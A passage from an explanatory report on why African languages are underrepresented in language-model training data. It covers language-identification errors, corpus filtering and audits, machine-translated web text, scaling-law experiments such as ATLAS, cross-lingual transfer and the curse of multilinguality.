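AfriCC sensibly requires two tools to agree. If each tool in the example made its mistakes independently, both would mislabel only about one page in a million. That would leave 10 wrong pages and 90 correct ones, so precision would rise from under 1% to 90%, though five more pages in the language would be missed. In practice the gain must be smaller, because both tools were probably trained on much the same religious text and probably mislabel the same lists of names. The method also excludes any language that either tool doesn't cover.

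### How the tools do on real web text

Developers have mostly tested language identifiers on clean text. FLORES+, a standard test set, has 997 sentences professionally translated into 222 language varieties, and GlotLID scores 96.5 out of 100 on the varieties it covers. CommonLID is an attempt to measure how well identifiers work on web text.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran three language identifiers on two recent Common Crawl releases and took up to 1,000 documents per language from each combination. They took up to 4,000 more per language from MADLAD-400, including its uncleaned version. More than 80 annotators, mostly native speakers from the research community, then highlighted the lines that were in their language. After cleaning, the set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. Only about an eighth of the lines had more than one annotator, but on those the annotators disagreed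 just 2.3% of the time, excluding English boilerplate such as "Related Articles".

The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. Each language counts equally. A language that a tool can't label scores zero in the column for all 109 languages.

| Tool | CommonLID varieties covered | Score on those | Score on all 109 | FLORES+, covered varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
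| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86.2 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 67.9 |

Every tool does worse on web text than on FLORES+, and GlotLID falls by 28 points. Some of the drop is because the two sets contain different languages. Similarly, CLD2 leads in the third column partly because it leaves out many of the harder languages that GlotLID covers.

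Even these scores are probably too high. Yoruba makes up about 0.6% of CommonLID's lines, a far larger share than on the web, and precision drops as a language gets rarer. The set also contains only text that some tool had already assigned to a language, so it can't include pages that all the tools miss. Coverage of African languages is very uneven, with 16,455 lines of Hausa, 2,290 of Yoruba, 1,355 of Shona, 168 of Igbo, 4 of Zulu and 2 of Nigerian Pidgin. Some volunteers ran out of documents to annotate in their language.

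To compare language identification tools on African languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues pooled CommonLID with five other test sets and kept only the languages that all the tools cover. GlotLID scored 88.7, FUN-LangID 73.5, and AfroLID, which was built for African languages, came last with 71.8. GlotLID's lead is partly due to overlap with its training data, since much of the pooled text is from the Bible, as is its training text for many of these languages.

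They also tried general-purpose language models on a smaller sample of the pooled text. On African languages, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. On 76 widely covered languages, the two were nearly level (91.8 and 93.5). The 24-point gap on African languages comes from all six test sets together, although Data Science for Social Impact attributes it to CommonLID alone. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but they would still be an expensive way to label billions of pages.

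Speed matters for the small tools as well. On one laptop, CLD2 labelled about 44,000 sentences a second, GlotLID 3,100 and AfroLID 66. At those rates, two billion sentences would take half a day, a week and most of a year respectively, although AfroLID would run much faster on a graphics processor. A builder who chooses CLD2 for its speed loses most rare languages at this step.

Mislabelling also hides real text. Data Science for Social Impact gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English, which someone building a Hausa or Chichewa corpus would miss. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a simple tool to remove stray English lines from their own data, it misclassified so much genuine Shona and Southern Sotho as English that they had to exempt both languages.

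### How much text cleaning removes

MADLAD-400 comes in two versions, one before and one after the final filtering. Comparing them gives some idea of how bad the labels were.

| Language | Characters before | Characters after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15 trillion | 9 trillion | 60% |
| Amharic | 869.9 million | 509 million | 59% |
| Yoruba | 415.6 million | 239 million | 58% |
| Swahili | 4.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 52% |
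| Hausa | 1.3 billion | 630.2 million | 48% |
| Igbo | 846.1 million | 251.4 million | 30% |
| Zulu | 1.2 billion | 257.4 million | 21% |
| Setswana | 302.3 million | 29.2 million | 10% |
| Oromo | 1.9 billion | 88.5 million | 5% |
| Shona | 10.6 billion | 266 million | 2.5% |
| Wolof | 213.4 million | 4.5 million | 2.1% |
| Sepedi | 2 billion | 28.2 million | 1.4% |

A ranking of African languages by the amount of text they have before cleaning would be close to worthless. Shona appeared to have more than twice as much text as Swahili before cleaning, but had a ninth as much afterwards. Sepedi went from almost five times as much as Yoruba to about an eighth as much.

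A language's writing system seems to affect how much of its text is lost in filtering. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which each have a distinctive script, kept 98% or more of their text, while nearly all the heaviest losses were in languages that use the Latin alphabet. One would expect this if most of the junk is English, French or nonsense that a language identifier has mislabelled, since French looks nothing like Khmer. But some of the filters detect features such as strings of capital letters, which those three scripts don't have, so they may have missed junk in those scripts.

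The filters removed some good text along with the junk. The rule that a page must have three lines of at least 200 characters suits essays better than forum posts. In CommonLID, the average line is 94 characters long in Yoruba and 213 in English. The limit on questionable sentences probably removed good text too. Many sentence labels will disagree with the document's label if a page mixes Yoruba and English, as many Nigerians do, or if it is pure Shona that the identifier keeps mislabelling. Nobody has counted how much good text the filters removed.

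### What auditors found in the text that remained

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited five widely used web collections. OSCAR and mC4 hold ordinary text in each language. The other three, ParaCrawl, CCAligned and WikiMatrix, hold pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other. Fifty-one volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, took 100 random lines from each of 205 language sections. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the paired collections, they also checked the translations.

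| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, average language | Correct, weighted by size | Languages less than half correct | Languages with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines. The two percentage columns show how this could go unnoticed. Weighted by size, 99% of OSCAR's text is fine, because almost all of it is in large languages. Its builders could check the total, see nothing wrong, and release seven language corpora that may contain no usable text.

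In the mC4 languages that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, an average of 16% of lines were in the wrong language and another 11% weren't language at all. They deliberately chose the smallest sections and those for which they had speakers, so these figures don't describe a typical language. But they also told the volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality of the sections they checked may be lower than reported.

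Kudugunta and colleagues modelled the audit of MADLAD-400 on this one. They noted the problems they found in each of the 498 languages, and a language could have more than one:

| Problem | Languages |
|---|---|
| Much of the text is from the Bible | 141 |
| Many very short documents | 42 |
| Much of the text is from Jehovah's Witnesses | 37 |
| Noise | 28 |
| Repeated page furniture | 15 |
| Pornography | 10 |

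For most of the 79 languages they dropped, the text was largely noise or amounted to 20 documents or fewer. They said they wanted to avoid giving "a false sense of how multilingual the dataset is". The dropped languages include Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak; Nyankole, Chiga, Nyoro and Soga from Uganda; and Fulah written in Adlam, an alphabet that two brothers in Guinea invented in the late 1980s. The auditors described the Adlam text as "good", so it was probably dropped because there was too little of it.

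Checks of web addresses showed that all the text labelled Chokwe, a language of Angola and its neighbours, was in Gilbertese, from the Pacific islands of Kiribati. Kudugunta and colleagues say they merged it into Gilbertese, but their published table still lists 3.9 million characters for Chokwe, and the document, sentence and character counts after cleaning are identical for the two languages. The checks also showed that the text labelled Fipa, from Tanzania, was mostly in two related languages, Mambwe-Lungu and Bemba. It kept its label, so anyone who takes the list of 419 languages at face value will count both Chokwe and Fipa as covered.

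### What people who don't speak a language can't see

The two auditors of MADLAD-400 judged whether a page looked plausible. When unsure, they searched for a sentence online and looked at the site it came from. To test how well a non-speaker can audit, Kreutzer and colleagues had one redo some of the speakers' work, and concluded that outsiders can easily detect the problems the team was looking for. That makes sense for pages of product codes, pornography, or French labelled as Sepedi.

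Auditors who don't read a language can't reliably spot bad writing in it. Kudugunta and colleagues say they couldn't detect machine-generated or clumsy text. A garbled machine translation into Igbo has Igbo words and Igbo spelling, and only someone who reads Igbo will notice that the sentences make no sense. A small sample can also miss bad documents. If a tenth of a language's documents are junk, a random sample of 20 still has a 12% chance of containing none.

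The language in religious text is usually good, but the subject matter is narrow. Missionary translators often spent decades on it, and for some languages it is the only long text in existence. MADLAD-400's median language has 8.5 million characters, about the length of two English Bibles at roughly 4 million characters each. A model trained on that much scripture will have seen words for Pharisees and fishing nets, but perhaps not for clinics, bus timetables or bank loans. Scripture may also dominate partly because the language identifiers were trained on Bibles in these languages and are best at detecting biblical text.

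### Machine-translated pages

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation without having to read the languages. They started with 10.9 billion pairs of sentences, supposedly translations of each other, from Common Crawl pages of 2017 to 2020. They then grouped pairs that shared a sentence, so an English sentence paired with both a Spanish and a Portuguese one formed a group of three. This gave them 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, and the number of languages each sentence appeared in.

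Sentences that appear in many languages are likely to be machine-translated, because few publishers would pay people to translate a page into eight languages, while software does it almost for free. Their lower translation quality supports this. On an automatic measure, sentences found in eight or more languages scored 68.3 on average, compared with 74.5 for sentences in only two. These sentences are more common in languages with less text. In the ten languages with the most text, the average sentence appeared in 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least.

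The content is also poor. English sentences that appear in eight or more languages average 60 characters, compared with 104 for those that appear in two. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic and put 40.1% of the most-translated ones under conversation and opinion, compared with 22.5% of the least-translated. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the most-translated sentences in that category and found that most came from throwaway articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that somebody wrote the articles in English to earn advertising money, then machine-translated them into as many languages as possible to earn more.

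Thompson and colleagues report that, among sentences that have a translation, 57.1% belong to groups of three or more languages. This figure does not describe the web as a whole, since only 9.4% of English sentences have a translation. They could calculate the share of sentences with a translation only for the 54 largest languages, so their conclusion that much of the web in smaller languages is machine-translated is an extrapolation for the other 36. They measured quality only in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The software that matched the sentences is also slightly more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which would inflate the result.

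Thompson and colleagues don't expect the pattern in languages that translation software didn't support, which in early 2020 included most African languages. Google Translate covered little more than a dozen of them then and has added dozens since, so later crawls are likely to contain more machine translation in these languages. Thompson and colleagues suggest using their method as a filter, since a sentence that appears in eight languages is a good candidate for removal even if nobody on the team can read it.

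Machine translation also affects the comparison between African and European languages. Kudugunta and colleagues suspected "lots of MT" in the Corsican text. Corsican has perhaps 150,000 speakers but 265.5 million characters after cleaning, more than Yoruba or Zulu. If they are right, some of the text that makes Europe's small languages look well resourced is machine-translated.

Wikipedia, which builders often treat as a source of good text, has the same problem in its smaller editions. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, Jacob Judah (2025) reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The administrator of the Greenlandic edition asked for it to be closed after finding that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it. Egyptian Arabic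 has the most articles of the African-language Wikipedias listed by Azime and colleagues, but a few users generated much of that total in bulk from English with templates. Azime and colleagues put the African share of Wikipedia at under 5%, and it would be smaller if only articles written by people were counted.

### How far the counts are off

Uncleaned counts are about twice the cleaned ones for Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, hardly worse than for English, but 40 times the cleaned count for Shona and about 70 times for Sepedi. The cleaned counts must still be too high, because they include any machine translation the auditors couldn't recognize. No audit has a figure for this in any African language. If machine translation were as common in the Yoruba text as volunteers believe it is in some African Wikipedias, roughly 100 to 140 million of the 239 million characters would be usable.

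It is harder to measure how much corpora understate the text that exists, because nobody can count pages that no crawler has visited. The best clue is that after a crawler was given 700 addresses, the number of pages collected in three languages rose by a factor of two and a half to four. The public web quite possibly has several times as much Setswana or Luganda text as the corpora do. Private messages and Facebook comments would add much more, but corpus builders can't access them and in many cases shouldn't.

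Neither error comes close to explaining the gap in the previous section. Faroese has nearly 1,300 times as much text per speaker as Yoruba. If crawlers and identifiers had missed nine-tenths of all the Yoruba online and none of the Faroese, the ratio would still be over 100. The main reason for the shortage of Yoruba text is therefore probably that people have put little of it on the public web. For Sepedi and Wolof, filters removed about 98% of the text labelled as each language, and it is much less clear how much of the removed text was genuine. A corpus builder would learn more from a few days' work by people who read those languages than from another crawl.

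## Training experiments on how the amount of text affects a model

Models tend to do better in languages with more text, but that correlation alone can't show that the extra text is the reason. Training experiments can test this more directly. Researchers pick a language and a model, change only the amount of text, and measure how well the model does.

### Scaling laws

These experiments usually measure a model's loss on held-out text, which the researchers set aside before training. The trained model predicts this text one token at a time. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The model's loss is the average over all the held-out text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

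Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The standard one has three parts:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of text. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

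For English, Longpre and colleagues found E = 0.67, A = e^6.18, B = e^8.25, and 0.41 for both exponents. Their formula gives these losses for a model with one billion parameters:

| Training tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from lack of text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

The second tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first. An extra billion tokens would therefore improve a model far more in a language with one billion tokens than in one with a hundred billion.

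### The ATLAS experiments

*ATLAS* is the largest multilingual study of this kind. Longpre and colleagues did 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained some models on one language, some on two, and others on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages or on the whole corpus. They measured loss in 48 languages, adjusting it so that differences between tokenizers would not distort the comparison. Seven languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, had a full series of single-language runs, and the paper gives fitted scaling laws for all of them except Yoruba.

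Their main change to the standard formula is to replace the plain token count D with "effective" data:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

The first term is text in the target language, the language in which Longpre and colleagues measure the loss. The second adds text in three other languages, each with its own weight τ, the value of a token in that language relative to a token in the target language. They got the best predictions by choosing the three languages that appeared most often in training mixtures with the target. These languages need not be related to it. The third term covers text in all remaining languages, with one shared weight. The function S discounts text that the model has already trained on.

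The researchers tested the formula by predicting the losses of runs they had left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When the formula counted only target-language text, R² for the largest multilingual models was −0.75. Adding a term for all other text raised it to 0.89. Giving three languages their own weights didn't change that score, but it raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82 for new mixtures of languages. So the loss in a language also depends on the text in other languages, and on which languages those are.

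### The ceiling on repeated text

A builder with little Yoruba text can train on it several times. The function S estimates how much that helps. U is the number of unique tokens, meaning those available before any repetition:

- S(D) = D, if D is no more than U
- S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ], if D is more than U

D/U is the number of epochs, or full passes through the text, so D/U − 1 is the number of passes after the first. The parameter λ determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. After r extra passes, the next token is worth e^(−λr) times as much as a new one. As the passes continue, the exponential term in S shrinks towards zero, which leaves

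S_max = U × (1 + 1/λ)

However often a builder repeats the text, it never counts for more than this.

The ceiling for Yoruba depends on estimates of U and λ. Longpre and colleagues count 770 million unique tokens of Swahili in MADLAD-400, or one for every 3.1 characters. At the same rate, Yoruba's 239 million characters would be 77 million tokens. Their sampling rates for the two languages suggest 64 million, so 70 million is a reasonable estimate of U. Longpre and colleagues fitted λ but did not publish its value. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used a formula of the same shape for repeated English text, and their result is equivalent to a λ of about 0.065. The other two values of λ in this table only illustrate what would happen if repeated text lost its value faster. The figures are millions of effective Yoruba tokens.

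| Passes through the text | λ = 0.065 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 261 | 228 | 179 |
| 10 | 547 | 362 | 208 |
| Unlimited | 1,150 | 420 | 210 |

Training on the text four times is worth between two and a half and nearly four times as much as training on it once. But even the highest ceiling, 1.15 billion tokens, is about 1/2,400 of the 2.8 trillion that Longpre and colleagues count for English. Doubling the amount of unique Yoruba text would double every number in the table.

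These ceilings are probably too high for very small languages. In the formula, another pass never does harm, but when Chang and colleagues trained the Goldfish models, more than ten passes through their 5-megabyte datasets often raised the loss on held-out text. The models had started to memorize the training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. This is one reason some builders cap the number of passes.

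### Six languages compared

Longpre and colleagues calculated the best combination of model size and amount of text for each computing budget in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The curves for the six languages are nearly parallel, and the researchers conclude that extra text and extra parameters bring comparable returns in every language.

The parallel curves are weaker evidence for this than they look, because model size and text have the same exponent in each of the published single-language laws. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with equal exponents, the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute always has the same number of tokens per parameter, (B/A)^(1/α). The curves would therefore be parallel even if one language gained much more from extra text than another. The more informative result is that the best number of tokens per parameter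 is similar in all six. The last two columns below follow from the published laws.

| Language | Unique tokens | Best tokens per parameter | Largest model before text repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 156 | 18 billion parameters |
| Russian | 705 billion | 163 | 4.3 billion |
| French | 363 billion | 133 | 2.7 billion |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 112 | 1.1 billion |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 169 | 47 million |
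| Swahili | 770 million | 202 | 4 million |

The curves for Hindi and Swahili bend upward because new text runs out, as the last column shows. For Swahili, this happens with a model of about 4 million parameters, smaller than any that Longpre and colleagues trained. Each further pass over the same text improves the model less, so extra computing is better used for a bigger model than for more training. At Swahili's ratio of text to parameters, Yoruba would run out at about 350,000 parameters.

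The English count may not be comparable with other published totals. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a dissertation that covers both MADLAD-400 and *ATLAS*, gives 2.8 trillion tokens both for English alone and for the entire corpus. Either the two counts come from different tokenizers or one of them is wrong.

The exponents vary widely, from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, but they are too unstable to support comparisons between languages. Taken literally, these two would mean that doubling the text cuts the loss from lack of text by 16% in Swahili and by 36% in French. But when Longpre and colleagues switched from single-language to multilingual vocabularies, French's exponent fell from 0.64 to 0.45 and English's rose from 0.41 to 0.63. The fitted E for Swahili is zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. Kudugunta surveyed more than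 50 papers on scaling laws and found that small choices in the fitting, which researchers often don't report, can greatly change the result. The pattern of falling loss and diminishing returns is much better established than any language's exponent.

### How much text in other languages helps

Cross-lingual transfer is the gain or loss in a model's performance in one language that comes from training it on text in another. It could matter a great deal for a language like Yoruba, which has far less text than English or French.

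In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues measured how the amount of training text affects a model by training more than 10,000 small models for 252 languages. The largest had about 45 million parameters. They first trained 1,989 models on one language each, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where that much text was available. They then trained 8,454 more on the same target-language text plus 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, either the most similar or the least similar to the target. They scored similarity by averaging measures of grammar, geography and shared vocabulary.

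Each result is given as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect. For languages with 1 million tokens of their own, the largest gain was equivalent to 33% more text and came from adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages. About 300 tokens of other languages therefore had the same effect as one token of the target language. The gain was 22% with dissimilar languages and 12% in the smallest models. Adding 10 million tokens had almost no effect, and going from 100 million to 1 billion brought no further gain.

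Adding a billion tokens in other languages made all but the largest models worse at languages with 10 million tokens of their own, and made models of every size worse at languages with 100 million. Yoruba, with around 70 million, would be in the range where adding other languages stops helping and starts hurting, at least in models this small.

Longpre and colleagues studied transfer in models with 2 billion parameters. They trained one model on a single language for 42 billion tokens. Then they trained a second model on an equal mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss:

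transfer score = (2 × single-language tokens − two-language tokens) ÷ single-language tokens

A score of 0 means that the second language neither helped nor hurt, because the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. Spanish has a score of 0.5 for Portuguese, so by the formula the mixed model would need 63 billion tokens, 31.5 billion of them in Portuguese. English has a score of −1.0 for Chinese, so the mixed model would need 126 billion.

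The table of transfer scores covers all pairs of 38 languages. English is among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, followed by French (16) and Spanish (13). Pairs that share a writing system score higher on average (−0.23) than pairs that don't (−0.39). Sharing a language family also helps, though less. Transfer often works in only one direction, and across all pairs the score from language A to language B is almost uncorrelated with the score from B to A (−0.11).

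Chang and colleagues got a different result on what makes training on one language improve performance in another. In their models, similar grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. The difference may come from the tokenizers. Longpre and colleagues used one vocabulary for both languages in a pair, so languages with the same alphabet could share many tokens. Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own tokenizer, which allows less sharing. If the alphabet does matter in ordinary multilingual models, Amharic and Tigrinya, whose script few other languages use, should gain less from English text than Hausa or Yoruba, though neither study tests this directly.

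The scores for African languages are not reliable enough to guide someone building a model. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred pairs directly, all among ten languages with far more text, and estimated the rest with a statistical model that explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores. In the full table in Kudugunta's dissertation, every language scores between −1.2 and −1.4 for Yoruba. For Swahili, English scores −0.7 and French about 0, a strange difference between two European languages that share an alphabet. The comparison is also unrealistic for these languages, because training on 42 billion tokens of Yoruba would take about 600 passes through the available text.

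Chang and colleagues found modest gains when they kept all the training text in a low-resource language and added text in other languages.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposes a simpler law. It groups languages into families and predicts the loss for each family from only that family's share of the training text. If so, Zulu text could help with Swahili, but French text could not. In Longpre and colleagues' test on new mixtures, this law had an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for theirs. It is therefore a fair approximation, but it seems to miss some transfer between families.

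Developers can also take a finished multilingual model and continue training it on one language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch. Starting from the multilingual model gave a lower loss until training reached between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even 144 billion tokens of Swahili would take 187 passes through all the Swahili text in MADLAD-400, so for African languages, starting from a multilingual model will almost always be the better choice.

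### The price of adding languages

The curse of multilinguality is the loss in each language's performance when more languages share a model of fixed size. The usual explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and each language takes up some of it. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect by training models on mixtures with equal amounts of each language, and added the number of languages, K, to the scaling law:

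L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D_t^β

L∞ is the loss that no increase in model size or text would remove, and D_t is the amount of text in the target language. The estimates are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that adding languages increases the loss from limited model size, which is called the curse of multilinguality. Adding languages also reduces the loss from limited text through cross-lingual transfer, since ψ is negative, as long as the amount of text in each language stays the same.

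By these exponents, a model trained on 50 languages performs as if it had about 2.6 times fewer parameters, but as if each language had about 2.9 times as much text. An 8-billion-parameter model would have roughly the capacity of a single-language model with 3.1 billion. English already has trillions of tokens, so it has little to gain from the extra text and more to lose from the smaller capacity. A language with very little text should gain more than it loses.

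Multiplying the highest ceiling for Yoruba, 1.15 billion tokens, by 2.9 gives about 3.3 billion effective tokens, less than 1/800 of the English total. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the gains from repetition and from other languages don't overlap.

Longpre and colleagues also calculated the cheapest way to add languages without making any of the existing ones worse. InfoQ (2026) gives the figures for doubling the number of languages, and the paper gives those for multiplying it by four:

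| Number of languages | Model size | Total text | Text per language | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 17% less | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 32% less | × 3.84 |

Training one model for four times as many languages therefore takes almost as much computing as training four separate models. The main advantage of the single model is that it needs less text, which low-resource languages lack. But users of every language get a model that is 1.4 times as large and costs more to run.

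These figures apply less well to actual African languages than to a hypothetical average one. The formula leaves out the effect of repeating text, and every mixture contained equal amounts of each language. Only the 50-language mixture included Hausa, Oromo, Swahili or Yoruba, and it must have repeated the text of the smaller languages many times.

Chang and colleagues found a much harsher curse in their small models. When a language had a billion tokens of its own, adding a billion in other languages was as harmful as removing 63% of its text, or 88% in their smallest models. The models still trained on all the target-language text, so the added text caused the damage. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, the reverse of the pattern for languages with little text. Each target language had its own tokenizer, so a badly fitting shared tokenizer can't explain the damage.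 The damage shrank as the models grew, which fits the capacity explanation, as does the milder curse in *ATLAS*.

Some recent work disputes the curse of multilinguality or the usual explanation for it. In 2025, Negar Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and saw no significant drop in performance as the number of languages rose. They also found that mixing English with other languages need not hurt performance in either, provided that each language has enough tokens. Datology AI calls the capacity explanation incomplete, though it sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in builders blaming their data. Still, if a builder adds twenty languages and much of the new text is mislabelled or machine-translated, a drop in quality could easily be mistaken for a shortage of capacity.

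Foroutan and colleagues' findings are compatible with *ATLAS*. By the *ATLAS* formula, going from 25 to 400 languages has an effect similar to halving the number of parameters, and in a model with 3 billion parameters that effect might be too small to detect. The curse of multilinguality looks severe in tiny models but mild in models with billions of parameters. For a low-resource language in a large model, lack of text is probably a much bigger problem than competition for capacity.

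### Small models against large ones

Chang and colleagues compared their single-language Goldfish models with much larger multilingual ones. The 1,154 Goldfish models have at most 125 million parameters each, and none trained on more than the equivalent of one gigabyte of English text. The researchers gave each model the first half of a sentence from FLORES and scored it on how much probability it gave to the actual second half.

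The comparison also included bigram models, which are little more than tables of how often each token follows another. Because they look only at the previous token, they can't keep track of a sentence's subject or topic. The last two columns show the number of languages in which the small model or the bigram model beat the large one.

| Large model | Parameters | Languages compared | Goldfish better | Bigrams better |
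|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 4.5 billion | 102 | 60 | 24 |
| XGLM, 30-language version | 7.5 billion | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 46 | 32 | 20 |
| MaLA-500 | 10 billion | 175 | 111 | 11 |

The 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model predicted text worse than a table of token pairs in 20 of its 46 languages. The Goldfish models outperformed the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM most where text was scarce. In languages with about 100 megabytes of text, Goldfish averaged 102.7 and XGLM 143.9, where lower is better. In languages with a gigabyte, the averages were close, at 76.9 and 78.6.

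The large models often had less text in these languages than the small models did. BLOOM's training data included only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, while the Goldfish project gathered at least 5 megabytes for every language it covered. The bigram models also used the Goldfish data. The comparison therefore can't separate the curse of multilinguality, which is the harm done by mixing languages in one model, from the harm done by leaving text out. It does show that a few megabytes of well-collected text can matter more than billions of extra parameters.

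The small Goldfish models were also good at grammar. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, they averaged 78.8% across 74 languages, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 3, a Google model with eight times as many parameters, averaged 78.0%. But the Goldfish models did only slightly better than guessing on reading comprehension (28.2%, where guessing gives 25%) and on choosing the right ending for a story (52.3%, where guessing gives 50%). Gemma 3 got 58.5% on the story endings but did no better than guessing on reading comprehension.

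### Word structure or lack of text

Some researchers have suggested that certain languages are inherently harder for models to learn, mainly agglutinative languages, which build long words from many parts that each have one meaning. In Swahili, for example, *ninakupenda* ("I love you") consists of *ni* (I), *na* (present tense), *ku* (you) and *penda* (love). Such languages have a huge number of distinct words, most of them rare. In fusional languages, such as Spanish or Russian, a single ending often combines several meanings.

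Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. The gap appeared even among the 1,989 single-language models from Chang and colleagues' 2023 study, which had equal numbers of tokens in each language. They then tested three explanations:

- **Tokenizers might cut words in the wrong places.** In fact, cuts matched the boundaries between meaningful parts more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%).
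- **Tokenizers might be less efficient.** Agglutinative text did take 3.5% more tokens, but this had no clear relationship with performance. A measure of how evenly the tokenizer used its vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.
- **Equal token counts might hide unequal amounts of content.** In the Goldfish models, whose training sets had been adjusted for byte premium, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

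They conclude that the gap comes from the amount of text, not word structure. The third result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The average score was still 8% worse for agglutinative languages (143.62 compared with 132.63), and this difference may be real even though it isn't statistically significant. The Goldfish models also differ from the earlier ones in size and tokenizer, so the adjustment for content may not be why the gap narrowed. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that confounding factors affect all three of their conclusions.

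The dispute makes little practical difference, at least for Swahili. Even if word structure accounts for all of the remaining 8%, English still has more than 3,000 times as many unique tokens as Swahili.

### From held-out loss to the systems people use

Held-out loss is especially useful for low-resource languages because anyone with some text can measure it, and most of these languages have no exams or labelled datasets to test a model on. But its reliability depends on the held-out text. Longpre and colleagues took much of theirs from MADLAD-400 itself, setting aside up to 20% of the text in the smallest languages. If that text is largely scripture or machine translation, a model can get a low loss by learning to predict those kinds of text. The researchers also tested on professionally translated sentences, which avoids this problem but covers a narrower range of writing.

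A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The Goldfish models often predicted text better than models dozens of times their size, yet they could barely answer questions about a paragraph. Chang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be less specific to each language than grammar is, so a large model could learn it mostly from English and apply it in other languages. If they are right, a large model could answer questions in Yoruba much better than you would expect from the amount of Yoruba text it was trained on, while still writing awkward Yoruba.

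These results are also hard to apply to the largest deployed systems, which are far bigger than the models tested. The models in the 2023 study had at most 45 million parameters, the Goldfish models 125 million and the *ATLAS* models 8 billion. Larger models should suffer less from the curse of multilinguality, and *ATLAS* found that they also benefit more from text in other languages. But a larger model has no more Yoruba text to train on, so there is still a limit to what repeating that text can add.

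AI companies train their systems further after pretraining, and may use licensed, translated or privately collected text that no public corpus contains. They rarely publish how much text they have in each language. A scaling law fitted to MADLAD-400 therefore can't predict how well a particular commercial system will explain a prescription in Hausa. To find out, someone has to ask the system in Hausa and have a Hausa speaker check the answer.

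## How skewed text makes tokenizers costlier for some languages

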